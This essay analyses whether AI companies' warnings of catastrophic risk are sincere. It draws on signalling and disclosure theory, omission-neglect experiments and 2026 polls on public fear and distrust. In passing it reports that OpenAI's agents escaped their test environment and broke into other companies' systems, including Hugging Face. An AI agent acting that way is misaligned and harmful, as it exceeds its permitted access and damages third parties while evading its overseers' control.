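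The company then gives up a valuable release. Among companies that have issued a warning, the listener thinks a sincere one would do this with probability 0.3 and an insincere one with probability 0.05. Because a sincere company is six times as likely to do it, the odds that the company is sincere rise from 4:3 to 8:1, and the listener's confidence rises to about 89%. Giving up the release is strong evidence of sincerity even though most sincere companies wouldn't do it, because insincere companies would do it much less often.

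An insincere company would have much less reason to go ahead with a release that had little commercial value. If it would give up such a release with probability 0.25, the same announcement would raise the listener's confidence only to about 62%.

| What the listener observes | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% |
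| A warning | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| After the warning, the company gives up a valuable release | 0.3 | 0.05 | 89% |
| After the warning, it gives up a release of little value | 0.3 | 0.25 | 62% |
| After the warning, it releases the valuable model | 0.7 | 0.95 | 50% |

If a company warns about a model and then releases it anyway, the audience should judge the company's sincerity almost exactly as it did before the warning. With these numbers, the release cancels the small boost that the warning gave to the company's credibility, but it does not make insincerity likely, since 70% of sincere companies would also have released the model. Critics often treat a warning followed by a release as proof of hypocrisy, and someone who thinks a sincere company would almost never release such a model should draw a much harsher conclusion than these numbers support.

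The listener must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. A company that has written one essay warning of catastrophic risk will probably write similar ones whether or not it means them, so the later essays add little evidence. If the listener instead multiplied the odds by 4/3 for each of ten such essays, they would end up about 95% confident that the company was sincere.

Outsiders often struggle to tell how much a company has given up. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public because of the model's cyberattack capabilities, but gave selected technology partners access. To judge how strong a signal this was, a listener would need to know what a general release would have earned, what the partners were worth to Anthropic, and how much the announcement helped its reputation.

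### Sincere and strategic at once

A developer's warning can be both sincere and strategic, though people often ask which one it is. A statement is strategic if the speaker chooses it for its effect on the audience, whether or not the speaker believes it. For example, a doctor who frightens a patient into giving up smoking usually believes the warning.

Spence's applicants are strategic too. They get diplomas to earn higher wages, but the diplomas are still reliable evidence of ability. In the example of the withheld model, the sincere company holds back only if convincing people is worth more to it than the $30 million it loses on balance by doing so. An executive could admit to this calculation without admitting that the company's fear was feigned. Holding back is evidence of sincerity if an insincere company, making the same calculation, would have chosen differently.

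Rosenstock makes a related point about companies' ethical principles. They may be honest statements of what particular people intend and still be useless for predicting how the company will behave, because the people who wrote them may leave or lose an argument about next quarter's revenue. The same could be true of a warning. Amodei might mean everything he writes about pacing, but a reader would still need other evidence to predict what Anthropic will do when a competitor overtakes it.

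Rosenstock also cautions against equating what a signal conveys with what its sender intended, because questioning the signal then becomes an accusation of bad faith. An analyst can say that a safety pledge is weak evidence of future conduct without accusing anyone of lying.

### Why silence should be bad news

Economists usually put communication into two categories, according to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. In cheap talk, speakers can tell any lie without a direct penalty. In verifiable disclosure, they can withhold information but cannot lie. The paper treats these as the extremes of a continuum. A chief executive's essay is close to cheap talk, while a test result in a system card is closer to verifiable disclosure, particularly if outside evaluators could repeat the test.

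Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that a rational reader can learn a good deal from silence when lying is impossible. Readers therefore treat every silence as bad news, which forces companies to disclose, a result called unravelling.

Imagine many developers whose models carry risks spread evenly from 0, the safest, to 100, the most dangerous. Each developer knows its own number, can prove it at no cost, and wants readers to think its risk is as low as possible. Readers know all this.

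1. If every developer stays silent, readers assume the average risk of 50. Any developer with a risk below 50 would look better by publishing its number, so it does.
2. The silent developers now have risks between 50 and 100, and readers assume the average of 75. Developers between 50 and 75 therefore publish.
3. The average among those still silent rises to 87.5, so developers below that level publish as well.
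4. Each round halves the distance to 100, until only a developer at 100 has nothing to gain by publishing.

In theory, each developer publishes its safety results without being legally required to, only to avoid being grouped with more dangerous developers. Readers then assume that any developer that stays silent is as dangerous as possible. If this worked in practice, governments would have little need to require safety reports, because a developer that hid a bad result would appear to have the worst one.

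### Why some companies stay silent anyway

Unravelling requires disclosure to be free, every company to have the information, and readers to notice when a company leaves it out. If any of these conditions fails, some companies can keep quiet.

Disclosure often has drawbacks. A detailed test result can reveal trade secrets to competitors, give a plaintiff's lawyer something to quote, or help someone misuse the model, for instance by describing how far it got in planning a biological attack. Suppose that publishing hurts a developer as much as 10 extra points of perceived risk would. Developers with risks above 80 will then stay silent. Their average risk is 90, so a developer at 80 would lower its perceived risk by 10 points if it published, just enough to offset the harm.

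Readers may also doubt whether the company has the information at all, a possibility Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose there are 400 developers, and 100 of them have never measured their risk and cannot prove that they haven't. The other 300 know their risk. The 200 with risks below about 67 publish, and the 100 with higher risks stay silent, as do the 100 that don't know. The developers that don't know have an average risk of 50 and those withholding their results average about 83, so readers correctly assume about 67 for a silent developer. A developer whose risk is 80 does better by staying silent than by publishing, because readers cannot tell it from one that hasn't measured its risk.

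This problem may be especially common with frontier AI, because tests for dangerous capabilities are new and developers don't all run the same ones. A developer can also exploit it by not running a test when it would rather not know the result. Dye's reasoning suggests that requiring developers to state which tests they ran could pressure them to reveal more, even if the law let them withhold the results.

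Some readers don't notice when a developer stays silent. Suppose half of all readers assume that a developer with no published number has an average risk of 50, while the other half draw the correct inference from its silence. If a developer wants the average estimate across all readers to be as low as possible, it will stay silent whenever its risk is above about 67. This is because attentive readers will assume a silent developer's risk is 83 and inattentive readers will assume 50, for an average of about 67.

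| Assumption in the invented example | Developers that stay silent | Their average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is free, everyone has the information and every reader notices silence | Only those at 100 | 100 |
| Publishing costs as much as 10 points of risk | Those above 80 | 90 |
| A quarter of developers do not know their risk | The untested, and those that know they are above 67 | 67 |
| Half of readers assume a silent developer is average | Those above 67 | 83 |

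In *Silence is Safest*, Bond and Zeng study another reason for silence, uncertainty about what the audience wants. A frontier developer has this problem when it publishes evidence of a dangerous capability, because a regulator may find the evidence alarming while an investor finds it attractive. A cautious company that can't tell which reaction will matter more might prefer to say nothing.

Bond and Zeng also cite research by Benjamin Bederson and colleagues (2017), which found that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while somewhat lower-rated ones did so to stand out from those below. One explanation is that the best restaurants already had good reputations and felt no need to prove themselves. A silent company can therefore occasionally be among the best, but a reader would need some other reason to think so.

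### Do people notice what is missing?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling directly in the laboratory. A sender privately learned a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or withhold it, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number, earning more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more when the guess was higher. If unravelling had worked, senders would have revealed every number except perhaps 1, and receivers would have taken silence to mean 1.

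Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the numbers they didn't see. As an invented example, if senders withhold every 1 and 2 but no other numbers, the hidden numbers average 1.5, so a receiver who guesses 2.5 is one point too high.

The senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were right on average. The receivers' guesses also matched the beliefs they reported, so they believed silence was less ominous than it was and weren't just guessing carelessly.

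These were simple games with small stakes, and players knew that the sender had the information. Someone reading a system card can't be sure that the developer has it, so the experiment may understate how easily people miss what an omission means. But regulators and journalists have more time and experience than laboratory participants.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Readers of safety documents rarely get such feedback because, although a developer may publish several system cards a year, outsiders seldom learn what it left out. They therefore have little chance to discover that they were too trusting. A column on the economic policy website VoxEU discussed these experiments and concluded that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

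The receivers at least knew that the sender was hiding a number. Outside the laboratory, people may not realise that anything is missing, which psychologists call omission neglect. In a 1992 experiment, David Sanbonmatsu, Frank Kardes and Paul Herr gave participants either a short or a long list of a camera's good points. Participants who knew little or a moderate amount about cameras judged it about equally good, and were about equally confident, whichever list they had read. They judged it more cautiously only when the experimenters made them aware that important information was missing.

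Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) investigated why in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*. They gave 171 students four comments about a bicycle. Some students read about its cornering, comfort, frame strength and styling, and the others read about its components, warranty, weight and ride. They then took the comments away and asked the students which features matter most in bicycles generally.

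On average, students named 2.25 of the features they had just read about and only 1.23 of those in the set they hadn't seen. The description had influenced their idea of what a good description should cover. The effect was strongest among students who knew little about bicycles:

| Knowledge of bicycles | Students | Features named from the comments they read | Features named from the other set |
|---|---|---|---|
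| Low | 91 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| Moderate | 62 | 2.18 | 1.42 |
| High | 18 | 2.22 | 1.78 |

The difference among the experts was not statistically significant, but the experiment included only 18 of them and couldn't have detected a small effect. It is therefore better evidence that novices are susceptible than that experts are immune.

If people read safety documents in the same way, a system card could shape what they think safety means. Someone who reads forty pages about cyberattacks may conclude that cyberattacks are the main danger, and never wonder whether the developer tested how the model behaves when it appears to be unmonitored. The developer may not have intended this, but Rosenstock observes that companies commonly emphasise a measure on which their product does well and omit related ones on which it does badly, and that people regard this as normal business practice. Even if every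 statement in such a document is true, its omissions can mislead readers, who will generally presume that it contains about as much information as they need.

People may be especially likely to miss omissions when the subject is catastrophic risk. *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* reports that people noticed missing information more readily when they were judging something near rather than distant, and when they were thinking concretely rather than abstractly. Many people think of human extinction as both distant and abstract. The experiments were about consumer judgements, though, so applying their findings to AI risk is speculative.

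People can become less likely to notice an omission as their memory of a message fades. In 1991, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Carol Sansone gave people a favourable description of a bicycle that left out its durability. People who judged its durability a week later rated it more favourably and more confidently than those who judged it immediately. They had forgotten some of the description and did not realise that it had never mentioned durability.

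Noticing an omission doesn't guarantee a good judgement either. *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* (Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney, 2026) explains that people who detect an omission often fill it with a guess, and that the guess can make them more confident by making them feel that they know. Readers may assume that an unreported test went well if they trust the developer, or badly if they distrust it.

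Sanbonmatsu and colleagues found that people overweighted the information in front of them less when they had thought about their criteria beforehand or could see a second product described by different features. To apply this to a system card, a reader might list the tests they want before opening it, or read two developers' cards side by side. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* notes that cues can also correct the bias, but someone has to provide them. Journalists and watchdog groups can do this for the public by pointing out what a document lacks.

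These results suggest that most lay readers will react too little to omissions in safety documents. Experts are more likely to notice omissions, but they may not penalise them. In the consumer experiments, experts with little information moved their judgements towards the middle of the scale, whereas unravelling requires readers to assume the worst. Disclosure theory predicts that AI experts will penalise a silent developer, but the experiments on omission neglect do not establish this.

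If both predictions are right, a developer that doesn't disclose a bad test result may damage its reputation among researchers and regulators but not among the public. Its incentive to disclose then depends heavily on how much those experts influence customers, journalists and the law.

Experts can also judge silence too harshly. In the example with 400 developers, half of the silent ones had never measured their risk, so an expert who assumed that all of them were hiding terrible results would be wrong about that half. But it is worrying in itself when a frontier developer has not tested a powerful model for a serious danger. Developers could reduce this guesswork by stating whether they did not run a test or are withholding its result for security reasons.

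## What the public believes about the risk and about the companies

Most Americans say they are worried that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and most say they don't trust the people who run AI companies. The clearest evidence for both is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September. It found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Asked about their trust in the leaders of AI companies, 74% said they had "not so much" (29%) or none at all (45%), and only 3% said they had a lot.

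The two percentages add up to 147, so at least 47% of Americans both worry about human survival and distrust the leaders of the companies that have been warning them about the risk. The true share is probably higher, since people who fear AI are unlikely to be unusually trusting of those leaders.

### How many people expect a catastrophe

The share of the public that seems to believe in the danger depends heavily on how a pollster asks.

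Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. The Express Tribune reported in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

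The Argument, an online magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June and got a much lower figure. In that survey, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Respondents | Opinion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
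| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

Some of the difference may be real, since The Argument's poll came before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and registered voters are not a cross-section of all adults. But the wording alone could produce most of it. Someone who agrees with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic that the chance of extinction within a decade is a little over 10% would say that extinction is not likely, but could reasonably call the risk significant and describe themselves as very concerned. That person would be in the minority in The Argument's poll and in the majority in the other two.

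Polls with fairly similar wording can also give different results. Android Central reported a poll in which 53% thought it "somewhat or very likely" that "AI will destroy humanity", almost twice The Argument's figure. People may agree more readily that AI will "destroy" humanity than that humanity will go extinct, since a civilisation can collapse and leave survivors.

These polls measure how far the message has spread and how many people find it believable, not how great the danger is. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* cautioned against assuming that majority opinion is a good guide to reality on this subject.

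The September polls also came at an unusual moment, and some of the alarm they recorded may fade as news coverage declines. Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown the day before Public First began its survey. Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic with a resignation post that drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In a four-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that major AI companies wanted to slow down (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

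People who expect AI to cause human extinction rarely treat it as an urgent political issue. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. By subtraction, only about 2% both thought extinction likely and named AI, so most of the voters who named it must have had other concerns about it.

This gap may exist because people expect the catastrophe to come long after they are dead, doubt that any politician could prevent it, or seldom think about the opinion they give a pollster. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *The Terminator*, but said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)).

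When the Quinnipiac University Poll made Americans choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. These results are compatible, because someone can worry about both and still consider human misuse the greater threat.

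The worry is also common outside the United States, where most frontier developers are based. Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Depending on the country, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Americans stood out mainly for the share who thought destruction almost certain, which was 17%, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries.

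### Low trust, and the demand for outside control

Poll respondents can mean different things by distrust. Someone who says they don't trust the leaders of AI companies may suspect them of lying, misusing personal data, caring only about money or being careless with a dangerous technology.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll came closer to measuring whether people would rely on the companies to handle the risk. Of 1,277 American adults, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from seriously harming society, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

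Other polls found strong support for outside control. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Months earlier, in February and March, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center had surveyed 1,330 citizens, of whom 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that even among the small group who expected AI's impact on the country to be very positive, 43% said the same.

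People can want the government to oversee AI without trusting it to do so well. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Yet 67% disapproved of President Trump's performance on AI, and few thought either major party would handle it better.

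Support for halting AI development depends on the alternatives respondents are offered. When Public First gave Americans two options, 48% said AI was good enough already and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who favour a pause when the only alternative is continuing would probably settle for a slower pace, which is also the position Amodei and Altman have taken.

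The public's distrust is mostly aimed at the industry as a whole. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults gave spoken answers to open questions between 23 March and 3 April, and researchers transcribed and sorted them. Most had little to say about particular AI companies because they didn't know enough to tell them apart. A developer that handles risk better than its rivals may therefore get little public credit for it, at least until people hear about something specific.

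Slingshot's researchers then told respondents that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and that the Department of War had blacklisted the company and signed a deal with OpenAI. Supporters of both parties praised Anthropic's refusal. One 27-year-old man in Ohio wanted to give the company a medal, and some respondents treated the blacklisting as a point in its favour.

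Anthropic's loss worked as a costly signal should, because people who might have ignored a statement of principles admired the company for it. But the pollsters had presented the facts in a favourable order, and respondents were judging the ethics of warfare. Their praise doesn't establish that they would find Anthropic's warnings about extinction any more believable.

### Whether people think the warnings are sincere

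Public First also asked Americans whether AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe their warnings. About half said they do, The Express Tribune reports, while 26% said such statements are marketing, meant to make AI products look more powerful or important. That leaves about a quarter who chose neither answer. Landymore concluded that people who doubt the industry's sincerity are "a loud minority".

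The result was similar abroad. Dima (2026) reported in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* that in all six countries, more people thought the warnings were sincere than thought they were marketing.

However, the two accounts describe the question differently. According to Dima, Public First asked whether employees of AI laboratories truly believe that AI will kill us all. According to The Express Tribune, the question was about AI leaders. The difference matters because a researcher has less to gain from advertising than a chief executive, and Coxon had given up his job only days before. If respondents had employees like him in mind, the poll may overstate how many people think Amodei or Altman is sincere.

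The choice between genuine belief and marketing also leaves out some common opinions. Someone who suspects knowledge bias, and thinks AI researchers have talked themselves into a false belief, would have to answer that the researchers believe their warnings. The half of Americans who gave that answer therefore include some who think the warnings are wrong. Someone who thinks executives are afraid and also enjoy the publicity would have to report only half of that opinion or refuse to answer.

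Suspicion that the warnings are marketing can account for at most about a third of the distrust of AI leaders, since only 26% of Americans hold that view and 74% have little or no trust in those leaders. The remaining distrustful people think the warnings are sincere or have no firm view. About half of Americans consider the warnings genuine, so at least 24% must consider them genuine and still distrust the leaders. These figures are rough because they combine two polls by different companies, taken about two weeks apart, but the gap between 26% and 74% is too large for those differences to explain.

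Like Karpf, people can believe a warning is sincere and still not want to rely on the person giving it. For example, a passenger who believes a bus driver's warning that the brakes are failing may well want to get off the bus.

Slingshot's researchers asked a question that mixes beliefs about the risk with trust in a developer. They quoted Elon Musk's statements that AI is "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and that it is much more dangerous than nuclear warheads. Then they asked, "Do you trust Elon Musk to manage the risks posed by AI?"

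A "no" to this question, without an explanation, would be almost impossible to interpret. The respondent might think Musk is lying about the danger to promote his own company, believe his warning but object to his building the technology anyway, think that nobody can manage such a risk, or simply dislike him. In another part of the survey, people's opinions of Musk's chatbot Grok had less to do with the chatbot than with how they already felt about him.

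Because people answered aloud, Slingshot's researchers heard some of their reasons. The warnings persuaded many respondents, but a majority didn't trust Musk to manage the risk. Several mentioned, without prompting, the contradiction of warning about AI while building it. A sizeable minority defended him, saying his intelligence and record made him better suited to the task than most. A poll that offered only "yes" and "no" would have shown the majority's distrust but not that many people found the warning convincing.

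Axios noted that critics see either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development. Critics who see marketing think the warning is false or exaggerated. The charge of hypocrisy makes most sense if the warning is sincere, because the critic objects to the company carrying on despite believing in the danger. Polls that measure only trust do not distinguish between these two criticisms.

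Dima reported that in the United States, people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 were more likely than Kamala Harris's voters to call the warnings marketing. Trump has called warnings about AI's dangers a "HOAX", but Dima's report doesn't establish whether his voters got their scepticism from him or already shared it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took the opposite view from Trump, arguing that if the people who develop the technology are clear about it, Europe should be as well.

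The parties differ less on the danger itself. In the Public First poll, 60% of Trump's voters and 70% of Harris's saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Some of Trump's voters evidently both doubt the industry's motives and fear its products.

### Which warnings move people

A person can accept that AI might end humanity and still not want to do anything about it. Campaigners have therefore tested which messages win the most public support.

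*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes such a test with 1,063 respondents. Existential risk was the weakest theme, and jobs and children were the strongest. The paper acknowledges that the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement drew more public and media attention than similar efforts, but argues that talking directly about the most severe risks won't build the popular movement its authors want.

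Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recommends a similar approach. It advises speakers to begin with problems that people already recognise, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. They should then discuss emerging problems, using the example of OpenAI's agents escaping their test environment and hacking other companies. Future catastrophes come next, first those that humans might cause with AI and then the threat from AI by itself. The speaker ends by proposing laws, on the grounds that frontier companies are not taking safety seriously.

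The Quinnipiac University Poll found more concern about people misusing AI than about autonomous agents, and hardly any of the voters polled by The Argument treated extinction as a leading issue. Engagious's argument for regulation relies on distrust of the companies.

These tests also bear on the suspicion that developers talk about extinction because it sells. Extinction would be a poor choice of subject for a company that wanted only to stir the general public. But a company might be trying to reach investors, customers or officials, and a warning that doesn't move the average voter could still impress someone deciding whether to invest billions in AI. In early 2026, developers shifted towards talking about job losses and cyberattacks. A company following this research would do that, but so might an honest company as those harms came closer.

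A message test measures whether people respond to a subject, so testing whether they believe the speaker requires a different design. The experimenter would give every participant the same warning, but attribute it to an Anthropic executive for some and to a departing employee, a university professor or a government official for others. Participants would then rate the danger, the speaker's sincerity and the speaker's competence separately.

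The experimenter would also need to ask participants whether they think the warning helps or hurts sales. The older experiments on motive suggest that people who think it helps and people who think it hurts would react in opposite directions. If they did, the average across both groups could hide a large effect of the source.

### Whether the warnings made AI unpopular

AI is unpopular in the United States, and people disagree about how much of that is due to the frightening things said about it. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American group that promotes new technologies, thinks they matter a great deal. He described the Public First survey results as a classic "tech panic", in which present harms are limited and fears centre on the future. In every country surveyed except Spain, at least a third of respondents said they rarely or never used AI. According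 to Dima, Chilson argues that most people have heard many scary stories about AI's future but have not felt its benefits, and that they will eventually have enough experience of AI to weigh against their fear.

Films, journalists and campaigners also tell such stories, but developers' warnings carry unusual weight because developers know the technology firsthand. Axios pointed out that the companies work with new models for weeks before the public sees them, so they are often warning about progress that nobody else can observe.

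A rival explanation is that people distrusted large institutions long before AI developers started warning them, and that this distrust now extends to AI. A more concrete one is that AI burdens people who see few of its benefits. According to Axios, until September the backlash had centred on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. Fortune (2026) likewise cited local opposition to data centres and higher electricity bills when discussing a March NBC News survey. AI was already unpopular in that survey, though less so than the Democratic Party.

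If the warnings were the main cause, opinion of AI should have worsened soon after the most dramatic ones. Several pollsters have asked the same question repeatedly, which allows a rough check.

| Opinion | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% in April 2025, and a March 2026 result close to the latest | 53% in September 2026 |
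| AI does more harm than good to society (Bentley-Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 |
| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly (Bentley-Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 27% in 2026 |

The April 2025 figure comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025). Between then and September 2026, the share expecting more harm than good rose by nine points, while the share expecting more good than harm fell by four, from 38% to 34%, and the share with no opinion fell by five. Some of the rise could therefore come from undecided people forming an opinion, rather than from large numbers of enthusiasts changing their minds.

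Most of this rise had happened by March 2026, when the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI. Over the next six months OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, Coxon resigned, Hubinger gave his estimate and Amodei called for a slowdown. Opinion on this question then barely moved.

The Reuters/Ipsos figure rose three points between August and September, to its highest level since the question first appeared in March. The September poll had a margin of error of three points. If the August poll had a similar margin, chance alone in the selection of respondents could produce a difference of about four points between them, so the rise might be real but is weak evidence that opinion changed.

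Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports surveys conducted with Bentley University, also provides evidence against the view that extinction warnings turned the public against AI. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023, the year of the extinction statement, to 31% two years later. If the statement did make people more negative about AI, the effect didn't last.

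These trends count against the idea that the extinction warnings of September 2026 caused a large and immediate fall in AI's popularity. They are less informative about slower effects, because Amodei's January essay and a good deal of talk from executives about job losses came before the March poll. The questions are also imperfect for this purpose, since someone might become convinced that AI will kill everyone and still expect it to be useful in daily life until then. A pollster could learn more by asking about extinction in identical words before and after a major warning.

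Long-standing distrust, by contrast, can explain why trust is low, but it can't by itself explain why opinion of AI improved between 2023 and 2025 and then got worse. Among adults under 30, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose quickly, from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

Some evidence still supports the explanation that people distrust AI companies because they distrust business in general. In Gallup's survey, 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 24% had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. The questions differ, but one might expect a wider gap if the developers' warnings had especially damaged trust in them. The public also has a low opinion of how Trump and both parties handle AI, which suggests that distrust extends beyond the companies. To test the explanation properly, a pollster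 would ask about the leaders of banks, drug companies and AI companies in the same survey and repeat the questions for several years.

Material interests probably affect opinion too. In April 2025, 60% of Americans with household incomes above $200,000 thought AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 38% of all Americans. Rich and poor had heard much the same warnings, but the rich may have had more reason to expect to benefit. In the Annenberg survey, 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. Talking Points Memo argued that opposition to data centres and fear of extinction are separate "channels of opposition" that happen to have the same target.

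The evidence so far does not support Chilson's prediction that experience will calm people's fears. The share of Americans who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, but public opinion of AI was worse in 2026 than in 2025. Gallup also cites research in which Generation Z adults became more negative towards AI despite adopting it. Use and fear can evidently grow together, perhaps because seeing how well AI writes a report makes young people worry about entry-level jobs.

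When it comes to jobs, it is hard to separate the effect of warnings from the effect of events. In Gallup's survey, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. Some of them may have seen colleagues lose work, while others may have heard this prediction from the industry. Slingshot's researchers told respondents that an AI executive had said on CBS's *60 Minutes* that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and asked how this made them feel about AI. 48% expressed fear or firm opposition to AI replacing workers.

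That result makes it plausible that executives' warnings hurt AI's image, at least when the warnings are about people's own livelihoods. But every respondent heard the quotation, so it's unclear how many would have said the same without it. An experimenter could settle this by showing the warning to a random half of participants and an unrelated text to the rest. Comparing people who follow the news with people who don't would be a poor substitute, because those already worried about AI are more likely to read about it.

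## The case that the warnings are self-serving, and the replies

About a quarter of Americans think the extinction warnings are marketing, as do some journalists, academics and politicians. These critics make three charges: that the warnings advertise the power of AI products, that they distract from harms AI already causes, and that they are a bid for regulatory capture. Critics often make all three together, but each would lead us to expect different behavior from the companies, so evidence against one may not count against the others.

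### Advertising the product's power

Marx (2026) argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue agents and civilisational disaster generate press coverage and impress potential investors. A column in Mint explains how this might work. Companies preparing to sell shares have spent enormous sums on infrastructure but can't yet point to many examples of AI bringing investors a quick return. They need another way to convey AI's potential, and people pay more attention to bad news than to good. When a company's agents break into another firm's computers, readers are alarmed at first and then impressed. Admitting the danger also makes the company look responsible, which helps it claim to be the best protection against that danger, and the columnist compares this to letting "arsonists be firefighters".

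The charge that the warnings are self-serving is strongest when they are aimed at investors, who need a reason to fund years of losses. Evan Hubinger's statements in September would suit a company seeking investment. Besides estimating the chance of extinction, he said that the risk from today's models remains low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Customers could conclude that the current product is safe, while investors could conclude that the future one has almost no limits.

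If the warnings were advertising, one would expect the most alarming ones to come from the companies that profit most from excitement about AI. In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in The Obsolete Newsletter that Elon Musk was the only current head of one of the biggest technology companies who had said explicitly that AI threatens human existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Jeff Bezos, the chairman of Amazon, had called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train large models, had grown in value from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, yet its head, Jensen Huang, dismissed a reporter's fears by comparing AI to a microwave oven.

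This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon already had profitable businesses, whereas a young company that needs billions from investors may benefit more from a story about unlimited power.

The timing of the warnings doesn't settle whether they are self-serving. Lovely noticed that Sam Altman played the danger down as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 Altman said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," and an essay he published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction. The next month Dario Amodei published a long essay about how good AI could make the world, partly in response to his reputation as a "doomer". If talk of doom attracted money, it would have been odd to give it up then. In 2026 both men's warnings became more alarming while their companies were considering share sales, as one would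 expect if the warnings were self-serving. But both men had also just seen OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, which would have alarmed a sincere executive.

AI companies' paid advertisements look very different from their warnings. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, drew on a study of more than seventy commercials for AI. Their themes included efficiency and help for entrepreneurs, and some recent television spots show AI organising book clubs or writing a child's fan letter. The companies evidently didn't think that talk of extinction would help sell chatbots to households. Anthropic's prospectus, the document its investors had most reason to study, was also milder about the danger than its employees' posts.

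The newsletter Big Technology said that if the warnings were meant as marketing, they were "a massive failure". Politicians responded with calls for hearings and pauses when the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations. The newsletter said the episode could hurt both companies' share sales. Investors still bought Anthropic's shares in November, so the warnings did not put them off altogether. That doesn't prove the warnings helped, because nobody knows what the sale would have raised without them.

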